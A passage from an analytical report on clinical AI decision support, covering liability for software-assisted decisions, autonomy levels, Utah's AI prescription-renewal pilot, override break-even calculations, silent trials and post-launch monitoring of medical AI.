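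Under the law of England and Wales, suing the software company is much harder than suing the doctor, which makes a claim against the doctor more likely. Lawton and colleagues explain that software supplied without hardware does not seem to count as a product under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. Even where the Act applies, the patient has to prove a defect in an opaque system, and the court considers the product as first supplied, not after later updates. A negligence claim against the doctor needs less evidence. Her hospital usually pays the damages, but only if she was at fault. She can ask the company to contribute, though its contract may rule that out.

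A European Union directive adopted in 2024 addresses part of this problem by treating software as a product. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but patients still have to prove part of their case. The directive doesn't apply in England.

Clinicians seem to expect to be blamed for decisions they make with AI tools. *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025) describes simulated consultations about starting insulin and about caesarean sections, in which real clinicians used a mock AI tool with actors as patients. Both the clinicians and the actors believed that the clinician would be liable whatever happened. This belief could affect clinicians' behaviour as much as the law itself, by making them either follow the tool defensively or switch it off, but it isn't evidence of how a court would rule.

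The usual reply is that responsibility should rest with someone who knows the patient. A record rarely shows that a man is afraid of needles or that a woman lives alone and has had two falls. Unless someone is responsible for considering such facts alongside the software's advice, they may be overlooked. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports a 2026 survey by the company Sermo in which 99% of physicians said that doctors should keep final authority over AI-assisted recommendations.

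According to EMARKETER, the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, the oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel and their co-authors argued in a November 2026 *JAMA* article that AI working alone could outperform doctors who use AI, so keeping a human in the loop may make care worse. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, answered that medicine also needs human judgment and intuition. Both sides have something to gain, since one of the authors invests in technology and another runs a health technology company, while Whyte's association represents doctors. Neither argument settles whether clinicians should review treatment changes, because the answer probably depends on the task. Senior doctors in Shanghai changed hardly any of the software's insulin doses, so their review can have added little. But a nurse in Nevada may have prevented serious harm by noticing that a patient was on dialysis.

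The reply works best where the clinician knows the patient and has time to think, and is much weaker for a doctor clearing a queue of requests from people she has never met. Lawton and colleagues don't want to remove the clinician either. They suggest that software could show the likely result of each treatment instead of recommending one, so that the clinician and patient make a decision the clinician understands. This resembles the haemoglobin forecasts used in dialysis, but nobody has shown that doctors make fewer mistakes with forecasts than with recommendations. Lawton and colleagues also mention a proposal for clinicians and software companies to share the cost of claims through insurance. That insurance could compensate patients whether or not forecasts reduce mistakes.

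### Where case-by-case sign-off ends

Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, propose five levels of autonomy, which help to separate real approval from other kinds of oversight. The examples below are systems from earlier sections, except the last:

| Level | What the software does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Presents information | An opioid risk score |
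| A1 | Recommends an action | A proposed monthly dose of an anaemia drug |
| A2 | Prepares an action that a clinician must approve | The blood pressure alert with orders already ticked |
| A3 | Acts within set limits, without approval for each case | Automatic paging of a critical-care team |
| A4 | Manages treatment and adapts over time | Software that keeps changing a patient's drugs as her condition changes |

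Case-by-case sign-off ends between A2 and A3. At A2, a clinician must give explicit and informed approval before anything happens to each patient. At A3, she may set limits beforehand or check the results later, but the action doesn't wait for her approval.

A level applies to one action in one workplace, so the same product can be at A1 for one task and A3 for another. The level doesn't measure danger, since paging a team without approval is much safer than giving a drug without it. Liu and Liu don't present A4 as a goal, and say that A1 or A2 may remain the right level for some tasks.

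A doctor who approves 60 orders in ten minutes has signed each of them, but hardly meets the "informed" standard. Her hospital is at A2 on paper, but in practice the software decides and she carries the liability.

### How Utah's software renews a prescription

Utah's pilot was designed to move from A2 to A3. The state's AI office can suspend certain state rules for a company that wants to test a product, which is known as a regulatory sandbox. Constantin (2026), in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*, reports that this allowed the company Doctronic to offer prescription renewals through a chatbot, although state and federal rules otherwise restrict prescribing to licensed professionals.

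The software can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a drug or change a dose. Renewing a prescription is still a treatment decision, and it can be the wrong one if the patient's kidneys have failed or she has become pregnant since the last prescription.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lists 192 drugs. They include lisinopril for blood pressure, metformin for diabetes, sertraline for depression, contraceptives and blood thinners such as apixaban. Controlled drugs, including opioids, are excluded. The agreement sets out these steps:

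1. The patient creates an account, and an outside company verifies her identity.
2. She photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose, and checks that the name matches.
3. The software queries Surescripts, a national network that holds prescription records from pharmacies. If it finds a more recent prescription with a different dose, a physician takes over.
4. The chatbot asks about the drug and its purpose, whether it is working, side effects, other medicines, recent illness and blood tests, allergies, and current symptoms.
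5. The software applies clinical guidelines. It either approves the renewal or passes the case to a physician licensed in Utah.
6. The pharmacist sees that the renewal came from an AI system and can send it to one of the company's physicians. The patient can also ask for a physician at any point.

The amount of human review falls in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Physician review | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
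| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy | A2 |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards | A3 |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month, afterwards | A3 |

In phase two, a physician still looks at every case, but the patient may already have taken the tablets by then, so phase two is less safe than phase one. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a second phase with even less review, in which the company would sample 10% of cases. That would remove most of the protection phase two is supposed to provide.

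In its proposal, which forms part of the agreement, the company says it will measure, among other things, how often the software approves requests and how often physicians agree. It doesn't say what figures the software must reach before the next phase. The state has said only that the software must show consistent safety.

### What the software cannot see

Doctronic does not need a patient's medical record to renew a prescription. It can rely on the photograph, the pharmacy data and her answers.

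For example, a woman of 70 who takes lisinopril might go into hospital with vomiting, where a blood test shows that her kidneys aren't working well. A doctor tells her to stop the tablets for now. The prescription still looks active in the pharmacy data, and the label on her bottle is genuine. If she doesn't mention the hospital stay, or has misunderstood the instruction, the software can't detect that she was told to stop. Her own doctor would see the discharge letter if he checked her records.

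In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy accepts much of this. It calls the medical record "a clinical narrative" and the pharmacy data "a fill record", and says missing information matters most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot covers. But the office recommended against making the record compulsory. Doctronic would have to encourage patients to share it or book a free video appointment, and record the reasons of any who refused.

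The office's best argument is that ordinary renewals aren't very careful either. A doctor covering for a colleague may approve a queue of requests with little review, and telehealth companies renew drugs for people whose records they have never seen. Utah's pharmacists can already give an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval. A strict rule would also shut out many people who have no regular doctor, a group that one estimate puts at 22% of adults in Utah.

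These comparisons are fair but incomplete. An emergency refill is meant to cover a gap until the patient can reach her prescriber, while the software could become her usual way of getting the drug. The office also cited physician review in phase one as a reason not to require records. That reason no longer applies once the pilot reaches phase two, when missing information becomes more dangerous.

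The other reason was that the list already excludes the drugs for which records matter most. Medical Economics (2026) likewise reported at the launch that the pilot excludes drugs needing regular laboratory monitoring. That seems inconsistent with the list, which includes lisinopril and spironolactone. Both can raise potassium to dangerous levels, which is why the Boston alert paired a higher dose of lisinopril with a blood test.

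The same memo proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats but can also cause them, and tightening the rules for several other drugs on the list. Patients on apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, which all increase the risk of bleeding, would answer questions about bruising, bleeding and planned surgery before each refill, and any worrying answer would go to a physician. They would also need current blood results and a physician visit after about 90 days. For chlorthalidone, a diuretic, the software would need a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill. These precautions are sensible, but the need for them suggests the original list was too broad.

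### Who pays if a renewal causes harm

On paper, the agreement places the risk on Doctronic. It leaves a harmed patient free to seek any legal remedy against the company, and it requires the company to cover claims against the state bodies that approved the pilot.

According to the May memo, however, Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", denied that the service created a doctor–patient relationship, and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. A court might have refused to enforce these terms, but they could still have discouraged patients from suing. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and, for prescription renewals, removing the cap and the denial of a doctor–patient relationship. It reasoned that the company was exercising the kind of judgment that exposes a doctor to malpractice claims.

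In phase one, a harmed patient could also try to sue the physician who approved the renewal. That physician is close to what Lawton and colleagues call a liability sink, because she usually hasn't met the patient and sees mainly what the chatbot collected. From phase two onwards, nobody has approved the prescription when it reaches the pharmacy. The patient would then have to sue the company, or perhaps a physician who reviewed the case late or badly. Lawton and colleagues predicted that systems without a nearby clinician would test how the law handles faulty software.

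The pharmacist's position is also unclear. In *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, the law firm Quarles asks how a pharmacist's own duty to check prescriptions applies when software made the decision, and whether a pharmacy in another state has to accept the renewal. If pharmacists still have to check renewals that physicians no longer review, some of the blame may move to the pharmacist.

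### Five months of results

Utah published results from the first five months in May 2026. Fierce Healthcare reports that the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and that the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. Where the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved the renewal in 97% of cases. The software passed the remaining 28% of requests to a physician, and physicians considered 31% of those referrals overly cautious. For every 100 requests, that works out roughly as follows:

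| Result | Requests |
|---|---|
| Software approved, first physician agreed | 66 |
| Software approved, only the second physician agreed | 4 |
| Software approved, neither physician agreed | 2 |
| Software referred the case, physician agreed | 19 |
| Software referred the case, physician thought it too cautious | 9 |

The 97% figure is biased in the software's favor. A second physician reviewed only the cases where the first had objected, which could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. Second physicians would probably have objected to some of the 66 approvals if they had checked those too, so the 91% figure is the better one to quote.

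Even that figure is weak evidence of safety. The physicians worked for Doctronic, though the state has started an independent review. The physicians judged each renewal on the information the software had gathered, so they would usually have missed a hospital visit that the software missed. They were also checking a decision the software had already made, which can encourage agreement. The American College of Physicians (2026) told Utah's medical board that agreement rates alone don't show that the software is safe to act independently.

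A fairer test would mix the software's renewals with ordinary ones from local practices and ask independent physicians to judge them without knowing which were which. Physicians judged drug doses this way in the anaemia trial in Taiwan, and found that doctors' own prescriptions sometimes needed correcting too. If ordinary renewals are as careless as Utah's AI office suggests, the software might compare well. The reviewers would need the full medical record, or they would miss the same problems as the software.

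Early safety reports are reassuring, but they are weak evidence that the system is safe. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident after about three months. The company rated the system's disagreements with physicians as a minor-to-moderate risk at most. Outside testers found weaknesses that people could deliberately exploit, though the office thought ordinary users were unlikely to be harmed.

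A patient who stays too long on the wrong drug may never realise it and so not report it. The samples are also small. Even if none of the 250 patients in phase one suffered serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could be as high as about 1.2%. Phase three would not be much better at finding rare mistakes. If one renewal in 1,000 were dangerous, 10,000 renewals would include ten dangerous ones, and a 5–10% sample would contain at most one of them on average.

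The state also had no solid evidence of benefit, because it planned to measure most benefits later. Matt Pavelle, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States result from patients not taking their medication, and that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting the prescription. The second figure includes people who can't afford their drugs, and a faster renewal won't help them. But some patients do go without blood pressure tablets because they can't get an appointment for weeks, and a cautious renewal may well be safer for them than none.

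### The medical board's objections and the answers

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after the software was in use. On 20 April, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They argued that every refill requires a clinical decision, because someone has to check for side effects and new drug interactions and ask whether the drug still works. Without these checks, a patient may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

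The state refused the next day. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), Utah Department of Commerce officials said medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and physicians were still approving every renewal. They also said the software had to check for the same things as a doctor, and that they could change or cancel the pilot if it failed to meet safety benchmarks. They invited the board to help review the results, and the two sides later set up a joint working group.

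The state's answer is a good response to the demand for immediate suspension, because a physician was approving every renewal, but it doesn't address the objection to phases two and three, when the software would act first. In June, the American College of Physicians focused on those phases. It urged the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals until independent evidence showed they were safe, and said that responsibility for harm remained unresolved.

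The board's own argument has a weakness, because it describes how careful doctors renew prescriptions, and busy doctors often take less care. But if existing renewals are careless, that is also a reason to improve them, and software that merely matches their speed may not do so.

Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests, because physicians had found many referrals too cautious. An unnecessary referral usually takes a physician a few minutes, while a wrong approval can put a patient in hospital. It would be safer to find out first why physicians had objected to 9% of the approvals. In August 2026, seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in phase one.

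### First prescriptions and federal law

Utah has meanwhile gone beyond renewals with another company, Nolla Health. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the company launched a pilot in September in which software can prescribe acne creams to adults who have never used them. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the software prescribes alone and a physician reviews the cases daily. Weekly checks of a sample follow. The software chooses only from treatments approved in advance and does not treat severe acne or prescribe tablets.

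Starting a patient on a mild skin cream is probably less dangerous than renewing a blood thinner for another 90 days. A regulator should therefore consider how much harm the drug could do if the decision were wrong, and not only whether the patient has taken it before.

The status of both pilots under federal law remains unclear. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. She asked whether Nolla's software is a medical device, whether it needed FDA permission before launch, and whether software may legally prescribe. The Doctronic agreement also leaves federal law in force.

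The FDA's exemption for decision support seems a poor fit for either product once it acts alone, because the third and fourth conditions assume that the software is advising a professional who can review its reasons. A physician who checks the case a day later is reviewing a decision the software has already made. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene, so the question may have little practical effect on Doctronic for now. But the FDA could reverse that position more easily than a formal approval, and a patient could still argue in court that the software should have been approved first.

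## How much weight the advice should carry, and which safeguards work

The systems described so far differ in what they produce, how soon a mistake would come to light, and how well researchers have tested them:

| System | Output | When a mistake would show | Best evidence | Who can override | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anaemia drugs in dialysis | Dose based on a forecast | Weeks to months | Small randomised trials with mixed results | Doctor | No proposal for some patients; second doctor and stopping rule in one trial |
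| Insulin in hospital | Dose | Hours to a day | Randomised trials: about as good as specialists in selected patients | Doctor or nurse | Daily review |
| Opioid risk scores | Risk score | Months | Randomised rollout with conflicting results on deaths | Doctor and review team | Team review, naloxone, safety plans |
| Sepsis alerts | Risk score with an alert | Hours | Small randomised trials: somewhat faster antibiotics | Nurse or doctor, sometimes only with a doctor's approval | No alert from COMPOSER when the data look unfamiliar |
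| Automatic paging | Risk score that calls a team | Hours | Before-and-after study | Critical-care team | No message for patients already in intensive care |
| Fluids and vasopressors | Learned treatment rule | Minutes for blood pressure, weeks for survival | Old records and simulations | Doctor | Penalties for dangerous doses, or a limit to common ones |
| Switching antibiotics to tablets | Recommendation | Days | Written cases | Doctor | Guideline-based advice alongside |
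| Treatment plans in Kenya | Written advice | Days to weeks | Large randomised trial with no clear benefit | Clinical officer | Red alerts that the officer must acknowledge |
| Prescription renewals in Utah | Renewal or referral | Months, if ever | Agreement by the company's own physicians | Physician, but before the renewal only in phase one | Limited drug list, referrals, later checks |

Insulin software has the best evidence of any system that proposes the treatment itself, probably because glucose responds quickly to insulin. The Shanghai trial took five days. A trial of anaemia drugs has to run for months, and a trial of opioid reviews has to run long enough to record overdoses, which are rare over any short period.

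Quick feedback helps only if it measures the outcome the advice is meant to improve. Blood pressure responds to a vasopressor within minutes, but the AI Clinician's developers trained it on survival after 90 days. Sepsis alerts have a different problem, because if a patient recovers after an alert and a course of antibiotics, the nurse may never learn whether he had sepsis.

Human control doesn't match the strength of the evidence. Doctors in Shanghai still approved every insulin dose, while Utah plans to drop prior approval for prescription renewals on much weaker evidence. It makes sense to give software more freedom where a mistake does little harm, as with automatic paging, but Utah's list includes blood thinners, where a mistake can cause serious harm.

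Somebody also has to act on a risk score. *Adoption and Acceptability of a Machine Learning–Based Risk Assessment Algorithm (CARES-ML)* (Thai and Lum, 2026) reports interviews with 27 nurses and clinicians at Singapore General Hospital. Since 2023, the hospital has used a score for patients' risk of death or a long intensive care stay after surgery. Staff thought the score could help in ambiguous cases but added little in routine ones. It came without clear instructions, and nobody was sure whose job it was to respond, so using it became a procedural step. In the SCREEN trial, by contrast, a named person had to respond to the sepsis alert.

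Medical AI usually has little evidence behind it. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched for trials of every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared by December 2025. The search found a registered prospective trial for 34 devices and a study of outcomes such as deaths or readmissions for three. It would have missed studies that don't name the device, and some devices may not need an outcome trial. Even so, a doctor can't take clearance as evidence that following a device's advice helps patients.

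### When overrides do more good than harm

Let *a* be the probability that the advice is right, *w* the share of wrong advice that clinicians reject, and *c* the share of right advice that they reject. Suppose that every rejection turns a wrong decision into a right one, or a right one into a wrong one. Overrides then correct (1 − *a*)*w* of all decisions and spoil *ac* of them, so they improve on always following the software when

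(1 − *a*)*w* > *ac*

which is the same as

*a* < *w* / (*w* + *c*)

With the published rejection rates from the intensive care simulation, *w* = 0.92 and *c* = 0.29, the break-even point is 0.76. This is what would happen to 100 recommendations:

| Advice that is right | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected | Right decisions afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 36.8 | 17.4 | 79.4 |
| 76 | 22.1 | 22.0 | 76.0 |
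| 90 | 9.2 | 26.1 | 73.1 |

Doctors who catch nearly all the bad advice can still make things worse if the software is usually right, because they have many more chances to reject good advice than bad.

The break-even point depends only on the ratio of *w* to *c*, which measures how well clinicians can tell bad advice from good. If clinicians reject advice at random, *w* = *c*, and their overrides help only if the software is wrong more than half the time. If they are ten times as likely to reject wrong advice as right advice, overrides help as long as the software is right less than about 91% of the time.

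Mistakes also differ in how much harm they do. If following unsafe advice does *k* times as much harm as a needless rejection, overrides help when

*k*(1 − *a*)*w* > *ac*

The break-even point rises from 0.76 to about 0.90 with *k* = 3 and to about 0.97 with *k* = 10. At 90% accuracy and *k* = 10, doctors would prevent 92 units of harm and cause 26, even though they would make fewer right decisions overall. Nobody has measured *k* for any of these systems, and it must vary a lot, because needlessly refusing a slightly higher dose of a blood pressure drug does little harm, while needlessly refusing antibiotics in sepsis could kill the patient.

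Leaving out the doctors who asked for senior help without stopping the unsafe dose gives *w* = 0.83 and a break-even point of 0.74. Counting requests for help on both sides gives a break-even point between 0.59 and 0.72. These differences matter much less under the tenfold weighting, where leaving out those doctors still gives a break-even point of about 0.97.

The Kenyan review of red alerts suggests a less favourable ratio, with 18 justified refusals and 214 unjustified ones. At that ratio, refusals did more good than harm only if a justified one prevented more than about 12 times as much harm as an unjustified one caused.

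### What the calculation leaves out

In Festor and colleagues' simulation, doctors shifted their vasopressor doses by an average of 0.08 µg per kg per minute after an unsafe recommendation and 0.01 after a safe one. A doctor might therefore reject an unsafe dose and still prescribe one closer to it than she had planned. Rejecting good advice, however, may do no harm, because several doses can be equally sound.

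The rejection rates also depend on how often the advice is wrong. A third of the recommendations in the simulation were unsafe. A doctor who sees one bad dose in 200 has little reason to keep checking for bad doses, so *w* would probably fall as the software improved. A hospital therefore can't assume that *w* would be 0.92 for software that is seldom wrong.

The errors in the simulation were also extreme. A hospital could program its software to block doses that extreme, leaving doctors to catch the subtler mistakes. Doctors would then reject a smaller share of the wrong advice they saw, although patients would be safer.

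The formula compares overriding the software's advice with always following it. It doesn't show whether doctors do better with the software than without it, which is usually what a hospital wants to know before buying. It also leaves out the time that checking takes.

Some kinds of override can be nearly always right, even if the average doctor rejects too much good advice. For example, a nurse might refuse to give a large dose of fluid because the patient is on dialysis. A hospital that banned overrides because of the average would prevent hers too. It would do better to work out which reasons for overriding deserve the most weight.

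### When a fact is missing from the record

For a decision whether to treat, a simple threshold helps. Let *p* be the probability that the patient has the condition, *B* the net benefit of treating a patient who has it, and *H* the harm of treating one who does not. Treatment is worthwhile when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, which means when

*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*)

If antibiotics do nine times as much good in a patient with sepsis as they do harm in one without it, the threshold for treatment is a 10% risk of sepsis, so a patient with a 20% risk should get antibiotics. These numbers and the ones below are invented.

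A fact the model lacks can change the probability. Suppose the score is 20% partly because the patient is breathing fast, and the nurse knows that he has just walked back from the bathroom. If a recent walk is three times as common in patients without sepsis as in patients with it, the odds of sepsis fall from 1:4 to 1:12, which is a probability of about 8%, just under the threshold. The sensible response is to count his breathing again in ten minutes before starting a drug.

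A missing fact can also change the threshold without changing the probability. Suppose a large dose of fluid has a benefit of 4 and a harm of 1 for most patients, which gives a threshold of 20%. For a patient on dialysis, the benefit might fall to 2 and the harm rise to 6, which gives a threshold of 75%. If both patients have a 50% chance of sepsis, only the first should get the fluid, so the nurse can be right to refuse it for the second while agreeing completely with the risk score.

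Before adjusting a score for a fact the model seems to lack, clinicians should check that the fact is really missing from its inputs. If the inputs include a patient's leukaemia diagnosis, and the model has learned that leukaemia changes blood counts, the score may already be lower for that reason. A nurse who then lowers it again counts the leukaemia twice. She can avoid this only if she knows what data the software uses, so a short list of inputs next to the advice may be more useful than an explanation of how the model works.

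The same reasoning applies to doses, although there is no single threshold. If a patient says she has stopped taking her tablets, a forecast that assumed she was taking them is no longer useful. The doctor should find out why she stopped, and probably restart the old dose.

### What software can learn from overrides

Developers can use a record of overrides to improve the advice, but only if they know why clinicians refused. Singh and colleagues propose five types:

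| Type | Why the clinician overrides | What should change |
|---|---|---|
| Context | She knows something that is missing from the record | The data the software reads |
| Judgment | She has the same information and disagrees | The model's estimate of the best action |
| Workflow | She agrees but lacks the time, staff or tools today | Nothing, and developers should leave the case out of training |
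| Protocol | A local rule takes priority | The software's information about the workplace |
| Capability | She lacks the skill or confidence to carry out the advice | The support she gets |

In one example, software recommends starting an SGLT2 inhibitor for heart failure. An experienced doctor makes a judgment override, refusing because the patient's potassium is too high. A nurse practitioner two years out of training refuses because he has never started the drug on his own, and refers the patient to a cardiologist. A third clinician accepts, but she accepts 95% of all recommendations, so her agreement is almost no evidence that the advice is right.

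Suppose a model correctly recommends a drug, but 35 of 50 clinicians refuse the recommendation because they don't feel able to carry it out. A model that learns from all 50 responses will rate the drug as a poor choice and stop recommending it. Singh and colleagues call this suppression bias. It does the most damage to advice that is correct but difficult to carry out, where clinicians have the most to gain from help.

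Their solution is to give more weight to skilled clinicians:

*β*(*κ*) = *β*₀ + *β*₁*κ*

Here *κ* is the clinician's skill in that area, from 0 to 1, and *β* determines how strongly her response affects the model. As a rough illustration, each response can be treated as a weighted vote. If the 35 clinicians who refuse have a skill of 0.2 and the 15 who accept have a skill of 0.9, with *β*₀ = 0.1 and *β*₁ = 1, the refusals add up to 10.5 and the acceptances to 15, so the software keeps recommending the drug. But if *β*₀ is 0.5, the refusals outweigh the acceptances by 24.5 to 21. The correction works only with suitable settings, which are hard to identify for a developer who doesn't already know the right answer.

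The measure of skill is even harder to defend, because the method estimates it from how well the current model predicts the clinician's responses. A doctor who is right when the model is wrong can therefore look unskilled. Singh and colleagues recognise this circularity, and would reject a trained model if its preferred actions were associated with worse outcomes in cases held back from training. Confounding by indication could still distort that check. They also warn that if skilled clinicians share a bad habit, the extra weight will reinforce it.

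The proposed reward also includes how insurers pay for care, because a referral can earn or cost money depending on the contract. Software trained on this reward could recommend an action partly because it is financially better under the contract. A doctor would need to know that before deciding how much weight to give the advice.

The framework is still a proposal. Singh and colleagues, who work for the company Altitude, say that tests of its predictions are under way. The five types are useful even without the mathematics, because a hospital could sort a few hundred overrides into them by hand. If half were workflow problems, retraining the model would waste effort.

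### When success spoils the data

Software that changes treatment also changes the records used to train later versions. Suppose that 30 of every 100 patients with a certain pattern of vital signs die, and an alert for that pattern prompts early treatment that cuts the deaths to 15. A new model trained on records from after the alert was introduced will estimate the risk for that pattern at 15%. If the alert threshold is 20%, the new model will not trigger an alert, doctors will treat these patients later, and deaths will rise again.

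Routine checks can lead to the same mistake. The original model predicts 30% and the hospital observes 15%, so the model seems badly calibrated even though it is working as intended. Developers need to record whether an alert led to treatment and account for that when they retrain. Even then, they have to estimate what would have happened without the alert, and the surest way to find out is to withhold it from a few randomly chosen patients. Few hospitals would do that with an alert they believed saved lives, but hospitals might accept it for a reminder about a long-term drug.

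Software that learns from overrides can also stop giving some advice permanently. Singh and colleagues imagine an organisation whose clinicians refer too few patients to heart specialists. The software learns from their refusals and recommends fewer referrals. Clinicians no longer have those recommendations to refuse, so the override rate falls and the system appears to be working better, while patients who needed a specialist get worse without one. Someone has to review the recommendations that the software has stopped making. The suggested methods are to compare them with guidelines and to reintroduce some occasionally as a test.

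### Silent trials

In a silent trial, software runs on live records but clinicians don't see the results. This is the easiest way to find out that a model performs poorly on a hospital's own data, and it puts no patient at risk. For example, the silent tests of the second Epic sepsis model showed that each hospital needs its own alert threshold.

Many silent trials are less informative than they could be. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 published between 2015 and 2025. Nearly all reported technical measures such as the AUROC, but far fewer checked the software's output against what was actually wrong with the patients at the time. There are no formal guidelines for running silent trials. In Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), Melissa McCradden, one of the researchers, says she would like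 them to become mandatory before hospitals adopt such tools. The case for that is good, but without agreement on what the trials should include, the requirement could easily become a formality.

A silent trial can estimate *a*, the share of advice that is right, if experts judge a sample of recommendations without knowing what the doctors did. It can't estimate *w* or *c*, because the doctors don't see the advice, but simulations and written cases can provide rough values for those. A hospital that used both methods before launch could estimate roughly whether its clinicians' overrides were likely to help. None of the hospitals described here has published such an estimate.

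### Dose limits, second opinions and written reasons

A dose limit is easy to check, and it works even at night, when a tired doctor may miss an unsafe dose. But the evidence for particular limits comes mostly from simulations and old patient records, and no trial described here tested a limit separately.

A ceiling alone may not be enough, because the neural networks in the Taiwanese anaemia trial kept jumping between no drug and the maximum dose. A limit on how much the dose could change from one review to the next would have stopped that. When a proposal breaks a limit, the software should withhold it and ask a doctor to decide, because trimming the dose to the highest permitted value would hide the error.

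Review by a second clinician has slightly better support. The most encouraging result comes from 19 hospitals where remote nurses checked deterioration scores before contacting the critical-care team. Fewer high-risk patients died there than at hospitals still waiting for the programme, but the study tested the whole programme, so it doesn't show how much the nurses' checks contributed. In the Taiwanese trial, a second doctor replaced about one prescription in 84, but both groups had this check, so the trial couldn't measure its effect. A second review is hard to justify for every routine dose, but much easier to justify for a large change in a dangerous drug.

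Clinicians also ask for a second opinion when something looks wrong. In the intensive care simulation, doctors wanted one in 40% of cases before seeing any advice and in 57% after seeing an unsafe recommendation. If a hospital used the software to justify having fewer senior doctors on at night, it would be removing one of its better safeguards.

Requiring a written reason for each override helps people learn from overrides. There is no good evidence that it makes individual decisions safer, and the extra work can discourage clinicians from overriding bad advice. A hospital could reduce that problem by offering a short list of reasons based on the five types, and by also asking for a reason after a random sample of acceptances. Those answers could show when clinicians accepted advice without having time to check it.

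### Monitoring after launch

Models can become less accurate as patients, laboratory equipment and medical practice change. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, says that most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated, and cites the unpredictable performance of older models during the Covid-19 pandemic.

*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, November 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. None reported a formal system for continuing oversight by clinicians, though nearly all had involved doctors during development and testing. Yesil doesn't name the review, so readers can't check how it chose the studies or what it counted as a formal system.

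The headline also overstates the finding. A hospital may have continuing oversight even if its study doesn't report it, because researchers often write up a launch before routine monitoring starts. Penda Health in Kenya, for example, tracked unresolved red alerts and coached its officers after launch. So "none of 12 reported it" is a poor estimate of how many hospitals lack continuing oversight, though it is a good reason to ask them what they do.

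*Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps*, a small British study, supports this. It applied a readiness checklist to two AI deployments by National Health Service providers. Data protection and purchasing were relatively complete at launch, but staff training, local testing, and plans for monitoring and stopping the systems were less so. The researchers designed the checklist themselves and applied it afterwards, and two deployments can't represent the whole health service. Still, it seems plausible that hospitals prepare best for requirements that can block a purchase.

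Hospitals that want to monitor clinical AI have little research to guide them. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* found 39 sources. A third were opinion papers or narrative reviews, and another third were simulations. It found only one guideline, which gave limited advice on what to measure. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (2026) says researchers still need to establish which measurements should trigger action.

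Monitoring is difficult partly because it takes many cases to detect a small decline in accuracy. Suppose 20% of sepsis alerts are correct at launch, and the hospital wants to know if that falls to 15%. A reviewer would have to check about 470 alerts for an 80% chance of detecting the change, which would take more than nine months in a unit with 50 alerts a month. Monitoring is therefore better at catching sudden failures, such as a laboratory changing its measurement units, than a slow decline. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* warns that a system can also stay accurate overall while getting worse for one hospital or one type of patient. Hospitals can miss these failures because subgroups take even longer to provide enough cases.

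Override rates are available much sooner, but they are only partly reliable as a warning sign. A sudden rise probably means that something has changed. A fall is ambiguous, because the advice may have improved, clinicians may have stopped reading it, or the software may have stopped making the recommendations they disliked. A colleague's monthly review of 20 accepted and 20 overridden recommendations would help to distinguish these explanations.

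### Rules for switching the software off

Liu and Liu suggest that a hospital should withhold, downgrade or suspend a system's actions when the conditions that justified them no longer hold. For instance, software that acts alone could go back to only proposing orders if the laboratory feed fails. Nobody has tested this, but it is better than having to use the system fully or not at all.

A shut-off limit strict enough to catch failing software can also stop acceptable software when it is applied repeatedly. In a round of 50 doses, the 5% limit from the Taiwanese anaemia trial would stop the software once a second doctor had replaced three. If the true failure rate were 10%, the limit would correctly stop the software in about 89% of rounds. If the true rate were an acceptable 2%, it would stop the software in only about 8% of rounds, but the chance of at least one false stop over 12 rounds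 would be about 62%.

False stops may be acceptable in a trial, where a pause does little harm. On a busy ward, staff who had seen several might start ignoring the rule. A hospital could respond to the first breach with a closer check and suspend the software only if the check confirmed the problem. If the failure could kill someone, the hospital should suspend the software at once and accept the false alarms. Utah's agreement with Doctronic sets no failure rate at which the renewals would stop, so officials would have to choose one after something had gone wrong.

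### Telling patients

None of the trials described here tested whether telling patients about the software makes care safer. In *Beyond the algorithm*, Agyei (2026) proposes a framework for hospitals that includes communication with patients and a route to redress after harm. The argument for telling patients is mainly about fairness, since patients who don't know that software contributed to a mistake can't complain about its role.

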